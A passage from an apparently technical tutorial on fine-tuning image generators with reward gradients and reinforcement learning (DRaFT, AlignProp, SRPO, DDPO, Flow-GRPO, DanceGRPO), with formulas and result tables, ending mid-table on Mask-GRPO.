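*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, which scores the finished image instead of a prediction. DRaFT can backpropagate through all 50 steps, but the gradients grew sharply with $K$, the number of steps backpropagated through, and results on an aesthetic score got worse beyond $K=10$. Limiting gradient size helped only partly. $K=1$ gave the best trade-off between reward and computation, although Xu and colleagues had found that setting unstable. It is unclear why the two studies disagree.

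The DRaFT-LV variant makes the single-step gradient less noisy. It adds a little fresh noise to the finished picture, repeats the last denoising step, and sums the gradients over several such copies. Using two copies made training about twice as efficient for roughly 10% more computation, since generating the picture takes most of the computation.

AlignProp, by Prabhudesai and colleagues, uses checkpointing to train through a random number of steps, from 0 to 50. Always training through all 50 made the model collapse within two passes through the training prompts, after which it drew the same image for every prompt. Training through a small fixed number of steps, $K$, avoids this but gives the early steps no direct signal. After equal training on Stable Diffusion 1.5, random truncation reached an average HPS v2 score of 3.30 on the paper's scale, compared with 3.14 for $K=10$ and 2.91 for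 $K=1$.

This contradicts Clark and colleagues, who found that smaller $K$ gave higher HPS v2 scores. Both comparisons used the training reward, so neither shows which $K$ gives better pictures. In a study with 500 responses per question, people preferred AlignProp to ReFL 71.2% of the time for image quality and 65.0% of the time for prompt match.

### Reaching the early steps without unrolling the chain

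Early steps determine most of a picture's content and layout, and later steps determine its fine detail. Prabhudesai and colleagues found this by switching off the trained LoRA matrices for different parts of the sampling run. Because all steps share the same weights, training only the last step also changes the early ones, but the reward gives no direct information about what the early steps should do.

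ReFL's single jump is too inaccurate at an early step, and the reward model would be scoring a blur. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, get around this with noise they already know. Their method, SRPO, generates a finished picture $x_0$ without storing activations and then adds noise $\epsilon$ to reach any chosen noise level:

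$$x_t = a_t x_0 + s_t\epsilon$$

Subtracting the same noise would recover $x_0$ exactly. SRPO lets the network estimate only a small slice $\delta$ of the noise and uses the known noise for the rest:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \delta\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - (s_t-\delta)\,\epsilon}{a_t} = x_0 + \frac{\delta}{a_t}\big(\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\big)$$

The reward model therefore receives the finished picture plus the network's error scaled by the small factor $\delta$. ReFL's jump scales the error by $s_t$ instead, which makes its effect on the picture 38 times larger when $s_t = 0.95$ and $\delta = 0.025$. Training needs one stored network evaluation at any noise level, and the gradient does not pass through a chain of steps where it could grow.

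The drawback is that SRPO's gradient is no longer the true gradient of the sampler. It measures how a small change at one noise level would affect an otherwise fixed picture, and leaves out how later steps would change as a result.

SRPO also changes the reward to the difference between two scores for the same picture. One score uses the prompt with a phrase added for a wanted quality, such as realism, and the other uses the prompt with a phrase added for an unwanted quality. The subtraction largely cancels any bonus that the reward model gives the picture regardless of these phrases, such as one for saturated colour.

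Two 2026 methods stay closer to the real sampling path. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LeapAlign*, sample a full path without gradients and pick two points on it, at times $k > j$. They then approximate the path by one leap from $x_k$ to $x_j$ and another from $x_j$ to the finished picture. The reward model scores the real picture, while the gradient follows the leaps. Write $G_k$ and $G_j$ for the derivatives of the network's output with respect to the weights at the two points, and $J$ for the derivative of its output at $x_j$ with respect to $x_j$ itself. Then

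$$\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta} = -\,j\,G_j - (k-j)\,\big(I-\alpha j J\big)\,G_k$$

$J$ is the only term that links the two steps and the only one that can make the gradient grow through the chain. The earlier method DRTune removes the part of the gradient that contains $J$, while LeapAlign multiplies that part by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

A leap across a long interval can end far from the real picture, which makes the gradient misleading. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) therefore replays the sampler's actual steps from saved values and recomputes only a few of them with gradients. It reports higher scores than earlier direct-gradient methods on most automatic measures, using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.2-Klein-base.

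### What the SRPO tests found

Shen and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev with HPS v2.1, an update of HPS v2, as the reward. They compared SRPO with the reinforcement-learning method DanceGRPO, their own implementations of ReFL and DRaFT-LV, and Direct-Align, which is SRPO without the two-prompt reward. The automatic scores come from the 3,200 HPD v2 test prompts. Five annotators also rated each model's pictures for 500 of these prompts, and the table shows how often they rated overall quality "excellent", the top grade.

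| Model | HPS v2.1 (training reward) | PickScore | ImageReward | GenEval | Rated excellent | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, untuned | 0.289 | 22.67 | 1.115 | 0.678 | 5.3% | none |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 22.98 | 1.195 | 0.656 | 3.1% | 16 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 22.93 | 1.178 | 0.636 | 4.7% | 24 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 22.80 | 1.218 | 0.585 | 3.7% | 480 |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 23.03 | 1.223 | 0.668 | 3.9% | 16 |
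| SRPO | 0.289 | 23.04 | 1.118 | 0.665 | 29.4% | 5.3 |

ReFL, DRaFT-LV, DanceGRPO and Direct-Align all scored higher than the untuned model on HPS v2.1, PickScore and ImageReward, but people rated their images excellent less often than the untuned model's. PickScore and ImageReward were held-out metrics, so even agreement between several reward models did not reveal the problem.

SRPO left HPS v2.1 unchanged and had by far the best human ratings. Direct-Align also reaches the early steps but did worse than the untuned model, so the two-prompt reward seems to have mattered more for the human ratings than access to early steps. The test somewhat favoured SRPO, which was trained explicitly for realism, one of the qualities the annotators judged. All five tuned models scored lower on GenEval than the untuned model, so SRPO's gain was in appearance rather than in drawing the right objects.

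The 5.3 GPU-hours correspond to ten minutes on 32 Nvidia H20 processors.

### Fast learning includes the reward model's mistakes

Reinforcement learning uses only the score of each picture, so it has to compare many pictures to learn which changes help. The reward gradient shows how changing each pixel of a single picture would affect the score. When tuning for an aesthetic score, Clark and colleagues' method was more than 200 times faster than DDPO, a 2023 reinforcement-learning method. Prabhudesai and colleagues reached an HPS v2 score of 2.8 in 48 minutes on four A100 GPUs, while DDPO took about 23 hours. These comparisons measure how quickly the reward rises, which is useful only as long as a higher reward means a better picture.

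The gradient points towards whatever raises the score, including features that the reward model overvalues. Clark and colleagues showed this by tuning Stable Diffusion so that an image classifier would label its pictures of mice as cats. The animals kept the shape of mice but gained cat-like textures, because the classifier relies heavily on texture.

Something similar can happen by accident with a reward meant to improve pictures. When Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on CLIP similarity alone in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, its CLIP score rose by 7.3% after 400 steps while its HPS score fell by 2.8%. Reinforcement learning can exploit the same errors, as DanceGRPO's human ratings suggest, but only after sampling pictures that trigger them.

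The basic update rule also has no KL penalty. ReFL and LeapAlign instead use the loss $\max(0, \lambda - r)$, which stops raising a picture's score $r$ once it reaches the threshold $\lambda$. Ba and colleagues object that the highest score a good picture can reach differs between prompts, so a single threshold pushes scores too far for some prompts. Clark and colleagues had the best results with a simpler remedy. After training, they multiplied the LoRA matrices by a number below 1, which moves the model part of the way back to the original.

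Adjoint Matching uses the reward gradient but keeps the KL penalty in its objective. *Efficient Adjoint Matching for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a version that trains up to four times faster, with comparable or better results.

### Rewards that have no useful gradient

An object count cannot serve as the reward because it has no useful gradient. A detector counts the objects whose confidence exceeds a threshold, say 0.5. If a slight change to the pixels raises a blurry dog's confidence from 0.41 to 0.42, the count stays the same, so the gradient is zero. At the threshold, the count jumps by one and the gradient is undefined. GenEval's checks have this problem, as does any test of whether text-recognition software read the right words.

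Developers can use the detector's confidence instead, since it changes smoothly. Clark and colleagues trained on the summed confidences and box areas to add strawberries to a fruit bowl or remove people from a market. Summed confidence rewards the presence of an object, but it is a poor substitute for counting because five dogs at a confidence of 0.4 have the same total as two dogs at 1.0.

A vision-language judge can work if the developer has its weights and uses a continuous output, such as the probability of "Yes". LeapAlign trained successfully with HPSv3, which is built on a vision-language model. A judge available only through an online service returns a score without a gradient.

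*Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) does not need a differentiable reward. It estimates a gradient from differences in reward between images, and its analysis relates this estimate to the gradient of a smoothed version of the reward.

### Why masked-token generators are harder

A masked-token generator samples discrete tokens from the network's probabilities and decodes them into a picture. Suppose the network gives a patch a 60% chance of a red-kite token and a 40% chance of a blue-sky token, and the sampler draws the kite. Raising the kite's chance to 61% doesn't change the picture, so the reward gradient passes back through the decoder to the chosen token's vector but doesn't reach the network.

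A common workaround replaces the drawn token with a weighted average of codebook vectors, here 60% of the kite vector and 40% of the sky vector. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025) passes such averages to the decoder so the gradient from CLIP and ImageReward can reach the generator. But the decoder learned to rebuild pictures from single codebook entries, and the reward model scores a picture decoded from a blend that the real sampler would never produce.

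*Coupling Models for One-Step Discrete Generation* (2026) describes this trade-off. Averages give a steady gradient but do not match real sampling. Adding random noise to imitate the draw matches sampling more closely but makes the gradient noisier. The straight-through estimator instead uses the drawn token to make the image and the average to compute the gradient.

Both papers apply these techniques to generators that fill the whole grid in one step. The standard masked-token sampler instead draws tokens in every round and ranks them by confidence, which adds a second discrete choice. Approximating all of these choices would add to the errors of a long chain.

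*Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) compared several gradient estimators on a MaskGIT model with 576 tokens per picture and a codebook of 16,384 entries. The CLIP gradient guided sampling without changing the model's weights. With every estimator, the CLIP score rose with more gradient steps, and the simple straight-through estimator did about as well as the paper's new method.

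## Tune a diffusion model with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each picture, so it can use a reward with no useful gradient, such as an object count. The generator makes pictures with some randomness at each denoising step, a reward function scores the finished pictures, and training makes the random choices that led to high scores more probable. The reward can come from an object detector, text-recognition software or a judge available only through an online service.

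Sampling takes the most compute, because training continually needs new images from the current model. Flow-matching models also need a change to their sampler, which is normally deterministic once the initial noise is drawn.

### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treated each denoising step as a decision. In their method, DDPO, the parts of a reinforcement-learning problem correspond to parts of the sampler:

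| Reinforcement learning | Denoising |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt $c$, the step $t$ and the current noisy image $x_t$ |
| Action | The slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$ |
| Policy (the rule for choosing actions) | The Gaussian $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$ around the mean $\mu_\theta$ |
| Reward | $r(c,x_0)$ after the last step, zero before it |

This view needs only the probability of each step, which is an exact Gaussian, so it avoids the problem that forced Diffusion-DPO to use a bound and an approximation.

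Training aims to raise the average reward. The gradient of a probability $p$ equals $p$ times the gradient of $\log p$, so the gradient of the average reward is itself an average over pictures that the model generates:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\Big[r(c,x_0)\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big], \qquad \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta = \frac{x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta}{\sigma_t^2}\,\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta$$

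The sampler obtained $x_{t-1}$ by adding random noise to the mean. Training moves the mean towards $x_{t-1}$ if the reward is positive and away from it if the reward is negative. Because the sampler saved every $x_t$, each term needs only one network evaluation, and gradients do not pass through multiple steps as they do in direct reward fine-tuning.

If all rewards are positive, this update reinforces every picture, though it reinforces the good ones more strongly. Subtracting a typical reward makes the gradient estimate much less noisy without changing its average. The difference is the advantage $A$, which is positive for pictures that did better than expected.

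### Reusing pictures with a clipped ratio

Generating pictures is expensive, so it pays to make several updates from one batch. After the first update, however, the pictures come from an older version of the model, $\theta_{\mathrm{old}}$. DDPO corrects for this by weighting each step by the ratio of its new probability to its old one:

$$\rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}$$

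For example, a single value in the image might have an old mean of 0.50, a standard deviation of 0.1 and a sampled value of 0.60. An update that moves the mean to 0.51 makes that sample 1.10 times as likely, and one that moves it to 0.53 makes it 1.29 times as likely.

The correction becomes unreliable once the two models differ a lot, so DDPO borrows a limit from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Training maximises

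$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where the clip function forces the ratio into the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a positive advantage, a ratio of 1.29 counts as 1.2. That is a constant, so the step has no further effect on the weights. If an update has instead made a good draw less probable, with a ratio of 0.7, the minimum is $0.7A$, which still has a gradient, so training can undo the mistake.

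### What DDPO and DPOK showed

Black and colleagues used DDPO to tune Stable Diffusion 1.4 for rewards that are hard to express in a prompt. When rewarded for small JPEG files, the model dropped the background and smoothed the animal in front of it, and when rewarded for large files, it filled the picture with sharp edges and high-frequency noise. On both tasks, and on a predicted aesthetic score, DDPO reached higher rewards than repeated rounds of reward-weighted training with the same number of reward evaluations.

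In another experiment, a vision-language model described each picture, and the reward was the similarity between the description and the prompt. Some prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike", had a success rate of zero before training. The model could not have learned from such a prompt alone, and results improved only because training on other animals and activities updated the same weights. Nearly all the pictures also became more cartoon-like, although the reward was not designed to encourage this. The study deliberately did not address over-optimisation.

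*DPOK*, from the same year, also uses the policy gradient but subtracts a KL penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. Like Diffusion-DPO, it applies the penalty to the denoising steps rather than to finished images, where it is easy to compute because each step is Gaussian. The paper also compares this method with supervised fine-tuning.

### GRPO compares pictures made for the same prompt

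PPO ordinarily trains a second network to predict the typical reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which came from language models, replaces that network with a group of $G$ pictures for one prompt. Each picture's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

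Suppose four pictures have rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.5. The squared differences from the mean are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.05, so the standard deviation is about 0.224.

| Reward | Difference from the mean | Advantage | Effect on the steps that made the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.342 | Much less probable |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.447 | Slightly less probable |
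| 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.447 | Slightly more probable |
| 0.8 | +0.3 | +1.342 | Much more probable |

Software that divides the sum of squares by 3 instead of 4 gives ±1.162 and ±0.387, which only rescales the update.

Reward models trained on human choices give scores that are comparable only between pictures for the same prompt, so comparing within the group suits them. Subtracting the group's mean score also stops an easy prompt, on which every picture scores well, from dominating training.

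The advantages then go into the clipped objective, averaged over pictures and steps, usually with a KL penalty:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{GT}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{t}^iA_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{t}^i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big)\right]$$

Every denoising step in generating a picture gets the same advantage. If early steps produce a good layout but a late step spoils a hand, the update treats them all alike. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, calls this a severe credit assignment problem. Training has to rely on averages over many pictures to separate useful steps from harmful ones.

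### Adding randomness to a flow-matching sampler

The ordinary flow-matching sampler is deterministic, so it has no step probabilities to compare. In May 2025, *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) independently solved this by using a random sampler instead, which should pass through the same distribution of noisy images.

Let $t$ run from 1 at pure static to 0 at the finished picture, with a step length of $h$. The ordinary step is $x_{t-h} = x_t - h\,v_\theta$, where $v_\theta$ is the network's predicted direction. The random version is

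$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\Big[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta\big)\Big] + \sigma_t\sqrt{h}\,\epsilon$$

The term $x_t + (1-t)v_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise, because $x_t$ is a mixture of $1-t$ parts picture and $t$ parts noise, and $v_\theta$ estimates the noise minus the picture. Each random step therefore removes a little more noise than usual and adds the same amount of fresh noise.

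For example, if $t = 0.5$, $\sigma_t = 0.7$ and $h = 0.1$, the correction reduces the noise level from 0.5 to 0.451, and the sampler adds fresh noise at a level of 0.221. The squares of independent noise levels add, so the combined level is $\sqrt{0.451^2+0.221^2}$, or 0.502, almost the original level. The small excess shrinks with shorter steps. In the Flow-GRPO tests, 40-step pictures from the random and deterministic samplers looked the same, while the random sampler at 10 steps produced blurred detail and shifted colours.

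Each step is now a Gaussian, so the ratio $\rho_t$ is easy to compute. The KL penalty also has a simple form,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{h}{2}\Big(\frac{\sigma_t(1-t)}{2t}+\frac{1}{\sigma_t}\Big)^2\big\|v_\theta - v_{\mathrm{ref}}\big\|^2$$

which is a weighted squared distance between the predictions of the tuned and reference models. It costs one extra network pass per step. Developers need the random sampler only for training. Both groups went back to the deterministic one for evaluation.

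### Flow-GRPO on counting, text and PickScore

Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on three rewards. The first scored pictures made from prompts in the style of GenEval. For counting prompts, it was 1 minus the relative error in the count, so a picture with three dogs instead of four earned 0.75. For colour and position prompts, a picture earned part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest for the right colour or position. The second reward, for text on a sign, was 1 minus the number of edits needed to correct the text as a share of its characters. The third was PickScore.

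They also scored the tuned models on DrawBench, a set of varied prompts, using measures that included DeQA, which detects visual distortions, and ImageReward.

| Training reward | KL penalty | Training reward on test prompts | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | See the starting values below | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval rules | No | 0.63 → 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval rules | Yes | 0.63 → 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
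| Text accuracy | No | 0.59 → 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text accuracy | Yes | 0.59 → 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 21.72 → 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 21.72 → 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

With the two rule-based rewards, the KL penalty barely lowered the final reward and prevented a large loss of visual quality. With PickScore, training without the penalty did not lower the quality measures, but different starting noise gave nearly identical pictures, a loss of variety that the table does not show.

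The largest gain was in position, where GenEval accuracy rose from 0.24 to 0.99, while counting accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.95. The same detector supplied the reward and the test score, so some of these gains may come from learning to satisfy the detector. Results outside the training range are better evidence. Overall accuracy rose from 0.64 to 0.90 on 20 kinds of object left out of training, and from 0.13 to 0.48 on prompts for five or six objects after training on two to four. On T2I-CompBench++, another benchmark, the score for spatial relations rose from 0.285 to 0.545, though the score for textures fell slightly. These scores are all automatic, so they do not show whether people preferred the pictures.

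### DanceGRPO on two generations of model

Xue and colleagues applied the same method to Stable Diffusion 1.4, a diffusion model, and FLUX.1-dev, a flow-matching model. They trained with HPS v2.1, either alone or with CLIP similarity. The CLIP scores and PickScores below come from 1,000 test prompts, and the other two columns use each benchmark's official prompts.

| Model | HPS v2.1 | CLIP | PickScore | GenEval |
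|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.239 | 0.363 | 0.202 | 0.421 |
| Tuned on HPS v2.1 | 0.365 | 0.380 | 0.217 | 0.521 |
| Tuned on HPS v2.1 and CLIP | 0.335 | 0.395 | 0.215 | 0.522 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.224 | 0.659 |
| Tuned on HPS v2.1 | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.230 | 0.561 |
| Tuned on HPS v2.1 and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.228 | 0.687 |

Using HPS v2.1 as the only reward improved every measure on the older model. On FLUX.1-dev, which already followed prompts fairly well, it raised the two preference scores but lowered both measures of how well the pictures matched their prompts. The pictures also had an unnatural, oily look. Adding CLIP as a second reward raised GenEval above its starting value but reduced the HPS gain.

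HPS and CLIP rewards use different scales, so Xue and colleagues compute a separate advantage for each reward and then add the advantages. This prevents either reward from dominating merely because its numbers are larger.

Artists preferred the tuned FLUX.1-dev to the original on 240 prompts. That seems to conflict with the SRPO tests, where annotators gave "excellent" ratings to a DanceGRPO model's pictures less often than to the untuned model's. The DanceGRPO model in those tests was trained with HPS v2.1 alone, which may explain some of the difference.

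Xue and colleagues left out the KL penalty because it made little difference to performance in their experiments. But in their examples, different starting noise tended to give similar pictures after tuning. The penalty prevented this loss of variety in Flow-GRPO, so a reward curve is a poor guide to whether to keep the penalty.

### Which steps and which noise

A developer can train on only some of the denoising steps. Xue and colleagues compared several choices of steps on HunyuanVideo, a video model that they used to make single images. Training only on the noisiest 30% of steps produced much of the gain, as expected if the early steps determine the layout, but worked less well than training on all steps. Their default is a random 60%, which includes both early and late steps and reduces the number of training passes by two-fifths.

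They also start every picture in a group from the same noise. The pictures then differ only because of the noise added along the way, so differences in reward depend more directly on the steps that training will adjust. In their video experiments, giving each video its own starting noise led to unstable training and exploitation of the reward. They give no comparable test for still images.

Sampling more pictures per prompt can also give a clearer contrast between good and bad ones. Xue and colleagues generated 16, 64 or 256 pictures per prompt and trained on the best eight and the worst eight. Rewards rose faster with the larger pools, but the 256-picture pool requires 16 times as much sampling as the smallest, so they leave it optional.

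*PAST* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead shortens each rollout. A small classifier estimates how clean the current image is, and the method also checks whether words that describe one object, such as "red" and "kite", draw attention to the same region of the picture. Sampling stops once both measures settle, so an easy prompt uses fewer steps than a hard one. An extra reward for moving away from the initial noise gives early steps their own feedback. This reward does not depend on what the picture shows, so a KL penalty that grows as the image becomes cleaner has to limit it. The paper reports maximum gains of 66.7% in computational efficiency and 29.5% in preference optimisation.

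*OP-GRPO* (2026) aims to reduce the waste in ordinary GRPO, which discards its images after a few updates, by reusing rollouts from older versions of the model. It corrects for the mismatch with importance sampling. This correction is likely to become less reliable as the rollouts get older, for the same reason that DDPO clips its ratios.

### Pairwise rewards and shaped advantages

*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP scores to illustrate a drawback of dividing by the group's standard deviation. One group of pictures scores 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390, and another scores 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369. Both groups have advantages of −1.342, −0.447, 0.447 and 1.342. The score gaps in the second group are a tenth as large and may be noise in the scorer, but they affect training just as much,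 so the generator can learn the scorer's quirks.

Pref-GRPO, a 2025 method, replaces absolute scores with a judge that compares every pair of pictures in the group. Each picture's reward is the fraction of its comparisons that it wins. With four pictures and a consistent judge, the rewards are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which happen to give the same four advantages as before. Pairwise rewards therefore help only if the judge is better at telling close pictures apart than a scorer that rates each one alone. Comparing every pair among 24 pictures also takes 276 judgements, while rating each picture alone takes 24.

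Sun and colleagues, whose paper dates from May 2026, change the formula for the advantage. They drop the group's standard deviation and raise each difference from the mean to a power greater than 1, keeping its sign:

$$A_i = \mathrm{sign}(\Delta r_i)\,|\Delta r_i|^{1+\gamma}, \qquad \Delta r_i = r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$$

With $\gamma = 1$, chosen here for easy arithmetic, the best picture in the first group has a raw advantage of $0.015^2$ and the best in the second has $0.0015^2$, a ratio of 100 to 1. The ratio is 1 to 1 under standard GRPO, and only removing the division by the standard deviation would make it 10 to 1. Dividing the raw advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch then restores a sensible overall scale while keeping the differences between prompts.

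Experiments compared SLAS with DanceGRPO, using the same two rewards for both and public prompts from HPD v2. A vision-language judge assigns UniGenBench++ scores from 0 to 100.

| Model | GenEval | UniGenBench++, short prompts | UniGenBench++, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.66 | 61.08 | 69.22 |
| With DanceGRPO | 0.54 | 60.64 | 65.72 |
| With SLAS | 0.67 | 62.60 | 68.32 |

SLAS beat DanceGRPO on all three measures, but it only narrowly beat the untuned model on GenEval and scored below it on long prompts. Accuracy at drawing text on short prompts fell from 37.64 to 28.16 under both methods. DanceGRPO also did much worse here than in Xue and colleagues' own test, where it reached 0.687 on GenEval with the same pair of rewards, a higher score than SLAS. Xue and colleagues used a private set of prompts, so training prompts may matter as much as the formula for the advantage.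 On Stable Diffusion 1.4, DanceGRPO scored 0.51 and SLAS 0.53.

GRPO-Guard and GARDO, two other 2025 responses to the same problem, change the clipping and the penalty rather than the advantage.

### Training without step probabilities

Some methods avoid step probabilities. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes FPO, which keeps the clipped objective but estimates the probability ratio from the ordinary flow-matching loss. If an update lowers the model's loss on a picture, FPO treats that picture as more probable than before. Diffusion-DPO similarly uses squared errors in place of probabilities.

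DiffusionNFT, a 2025 method, turns the problem into a form of supervised training. The current model $v_{\mathrm{old}}$ generates pictures with any sampler, random or not, and each picture gets a reward $r$ between 0 and 1. Training then adds noise to the finished pictures, as in pretraining, and minimises

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r\,\|v^+ - v\|^2 + (1-r)\,\|v^- - v\|^2\Big], \qquad v^{\pm} = v_{\mathrm{old}} \pm b\,(v_\theta - v_{\mathrm{old}})$$

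where $v$ is the usual flow-matching target and $b$ is a constant. For a good picture, the loss pulls the new model's prediction towards the target. For a bad one it pulls the mirror image of the new prediction towards the target, which pushes the prediction itself the other way.

Setting the gradient to zero shows where this leads. If a share $s$ of the pictures that could lie under a given noisy image are good, and $v_{\mathrm{good}}$ is the average target over those, the best prediction is

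$$v_\theta = v_{\mathrm{old}} + \frac{2s}{b}\,\big(v_{\mathrm{good}} - v_{\mathrm{old}}\big)$$

With $s = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, the model moves exactly to the average for good pictures. With $b = 0.5$, it moves twice as far, past that average, much as guidance moves past the prompted prediction. Developers need to store only finished pictures and their rewards, not whole rollouts. The method also learns from bad pictures, unlike training on winners alone.

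### Practical settings

The settings of the two 2025 methods differ in most respects, which is a sign of how little of this is settled.

| Setting | Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | DanceGRPO on FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures per prompt | 24 | 12 |
| Sampling steps in training | 10 | 25 |
| Steps trained on | All | A random 60% |
| Noise level | 0.7, scaled by $\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$ | 0.3, constant |
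| KL weight | 0.04 for rules, 0.01 for PickScore | None |
| Hardware | 24 Nvidia A800 GPUs | 32 Nvidia H800 GPUs |

**Group size.** A larger group gives a steadier estimate of the mean reward. The standard error is 29% of the standard deviation of the rewards with 12 pictures and 20% with 24, but the larger group requires generating twice as many pictures. Neither paper compares group sizes, so 12 and 24 are working values that may not be optimal.

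**Number of steps.** Cutting the sampler from 40 steps to 10 during training made Flow-GRPO more than four times faster with no loss in the final reward. The 10-step pictures were visibly worse, but the method only compares pictures within the same group. Five steps gave no consistent speed-up and sometimes slowed learning.

**Noise.** In Flow-GRPO's text-rendering tests, a noise level of 0.1 left too little variety within each group and slowed learning. Learning was fastest at 0.7, and 1.0 brought no gain over that. Higher levels degraded the pictures so much that every reward was zero and training failed. DanceGRPO sometimes produced noisy pictures at levels above 0.3. The two papers' levels can't be compared directly, because the noise strength in Flow-GRPO changes during sampling. At a level of 0.7, it is 2.1 at $t = 0.9$, 0.7 halfway through and 0.23 at $t = 0.1$.

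Liu and colleagues set the weight of Flow-GRPO's KL penalty so that the distance from the original model stayed small and nearly constant during training. A run with the penalty takes longer to reach the same reward, but they found that stopping an unpenalised run early was not an adequate substitute.

Xue and colleagues found that classifier-free guidance made training unstable, so they switch it off while sampling from FLUX.1-dev. Stable Diffusion needs guidance to make usable pictures, so with that model they train the prompted and unprompted predictions together, which doubles memory use, and make only one update per batch.

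DanceGRPO uses 32 prompts per iteration, or 384 images, and makes four updates from them with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. Its clip range is only 0.0001. Common implementations average the log-probability over all the values in an image instead of summing it, which keeps the probability ratios so close to 1 that a clip range of 0.2 would never take effect.

**Compute.** Each iteration generates 384 pictures, which takes 9,600 network passes at 25 steps per picture. Training on 15 of those steps takes another 5,760 passes, which also need gradients. Xue and colleagues show FLUX.1-dev results up to iteration 300, by which point the model has made about 115,000 pictures. In the SRPO comparison, DanceGRPO's training took 480 GPU-hours.

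### When it is worth the cost

Reinforcement learning has its clearest benefit when the goal is a rule that software can check. Stored preference pairs rarely isolate counting or spelling, and the reward models trained on them count poorly, but a detector can score new images without human labels. The rule should give partial credit, because if every image in a group scores zero, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Flow-GRPO often avoids this by giving a reward of 0.75 when an image shows three of the four dogs requested. Mixing easy and hard prompts, as DDPO did, helps in the remaining cases. Even a yes-or-no reward can work, since DanceGRPO also learned from HPS scores converted to 1 above a threshold and 0 below it.

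It also suits a new model for which nobody has collected preferences, because the training pictures come from that model. DPO has the same advantage if its preference pairs are freshly generated. Liu and colleagues tested DPO using the best and worst picture in each Flow-GRPO group as a preference pair. DPO did better when the model generating the pictures was updated every 40 steps than when it stayed fixed, and Flow-GRPO did better than either. They measured only the training reward, so the comparison shows which method optimises faster but doesn't establish which makes better pictures.

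The case for reinforcement learning is weaker when the reward is a neural network whose gradient is available. In Xue and colleagues' own comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4, DanceGRPO reached an HPS v2.1 score of 0.365 and ReFL reached 0.357, while online DPO barely improved on the base model's 0.239. If differentiating the reward gets that close with a fraction of the compute, reinforcement learning needs some other advantage, such as the ability to use a second reward that cannot be differentiated.

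When people have already compared pictures from a similar model and the aim is general appeal, training on those stored pairs still takes less computation than reinforcement learning. A DPO update needs four network passes per pair. DanceGRPO on FLUX.1-dev needs 25 passes to generate each picture and 15 to train on it, and it also has to run the reward model.

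## Tune a masked-token generator with reinforcement learning

GRPO can tune a masked-token generator too, but it needs a probability for each unmasking step. The sampler discards most of the tokens it draws, so it is unclear which draws should count toward that probability.

Luo and colleagues compared three options for Mask-GRPO, their October 2025 method, which they describe as the first to apply GRPO to masked-token generators.

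### The probability of one unmasking step

Suppose four positions are hidden and the schedule lets the sampler keep one token.

| Position | Probability of the token drawn | Code with a probability of 0.7 or more | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | The one drawn | Kept |
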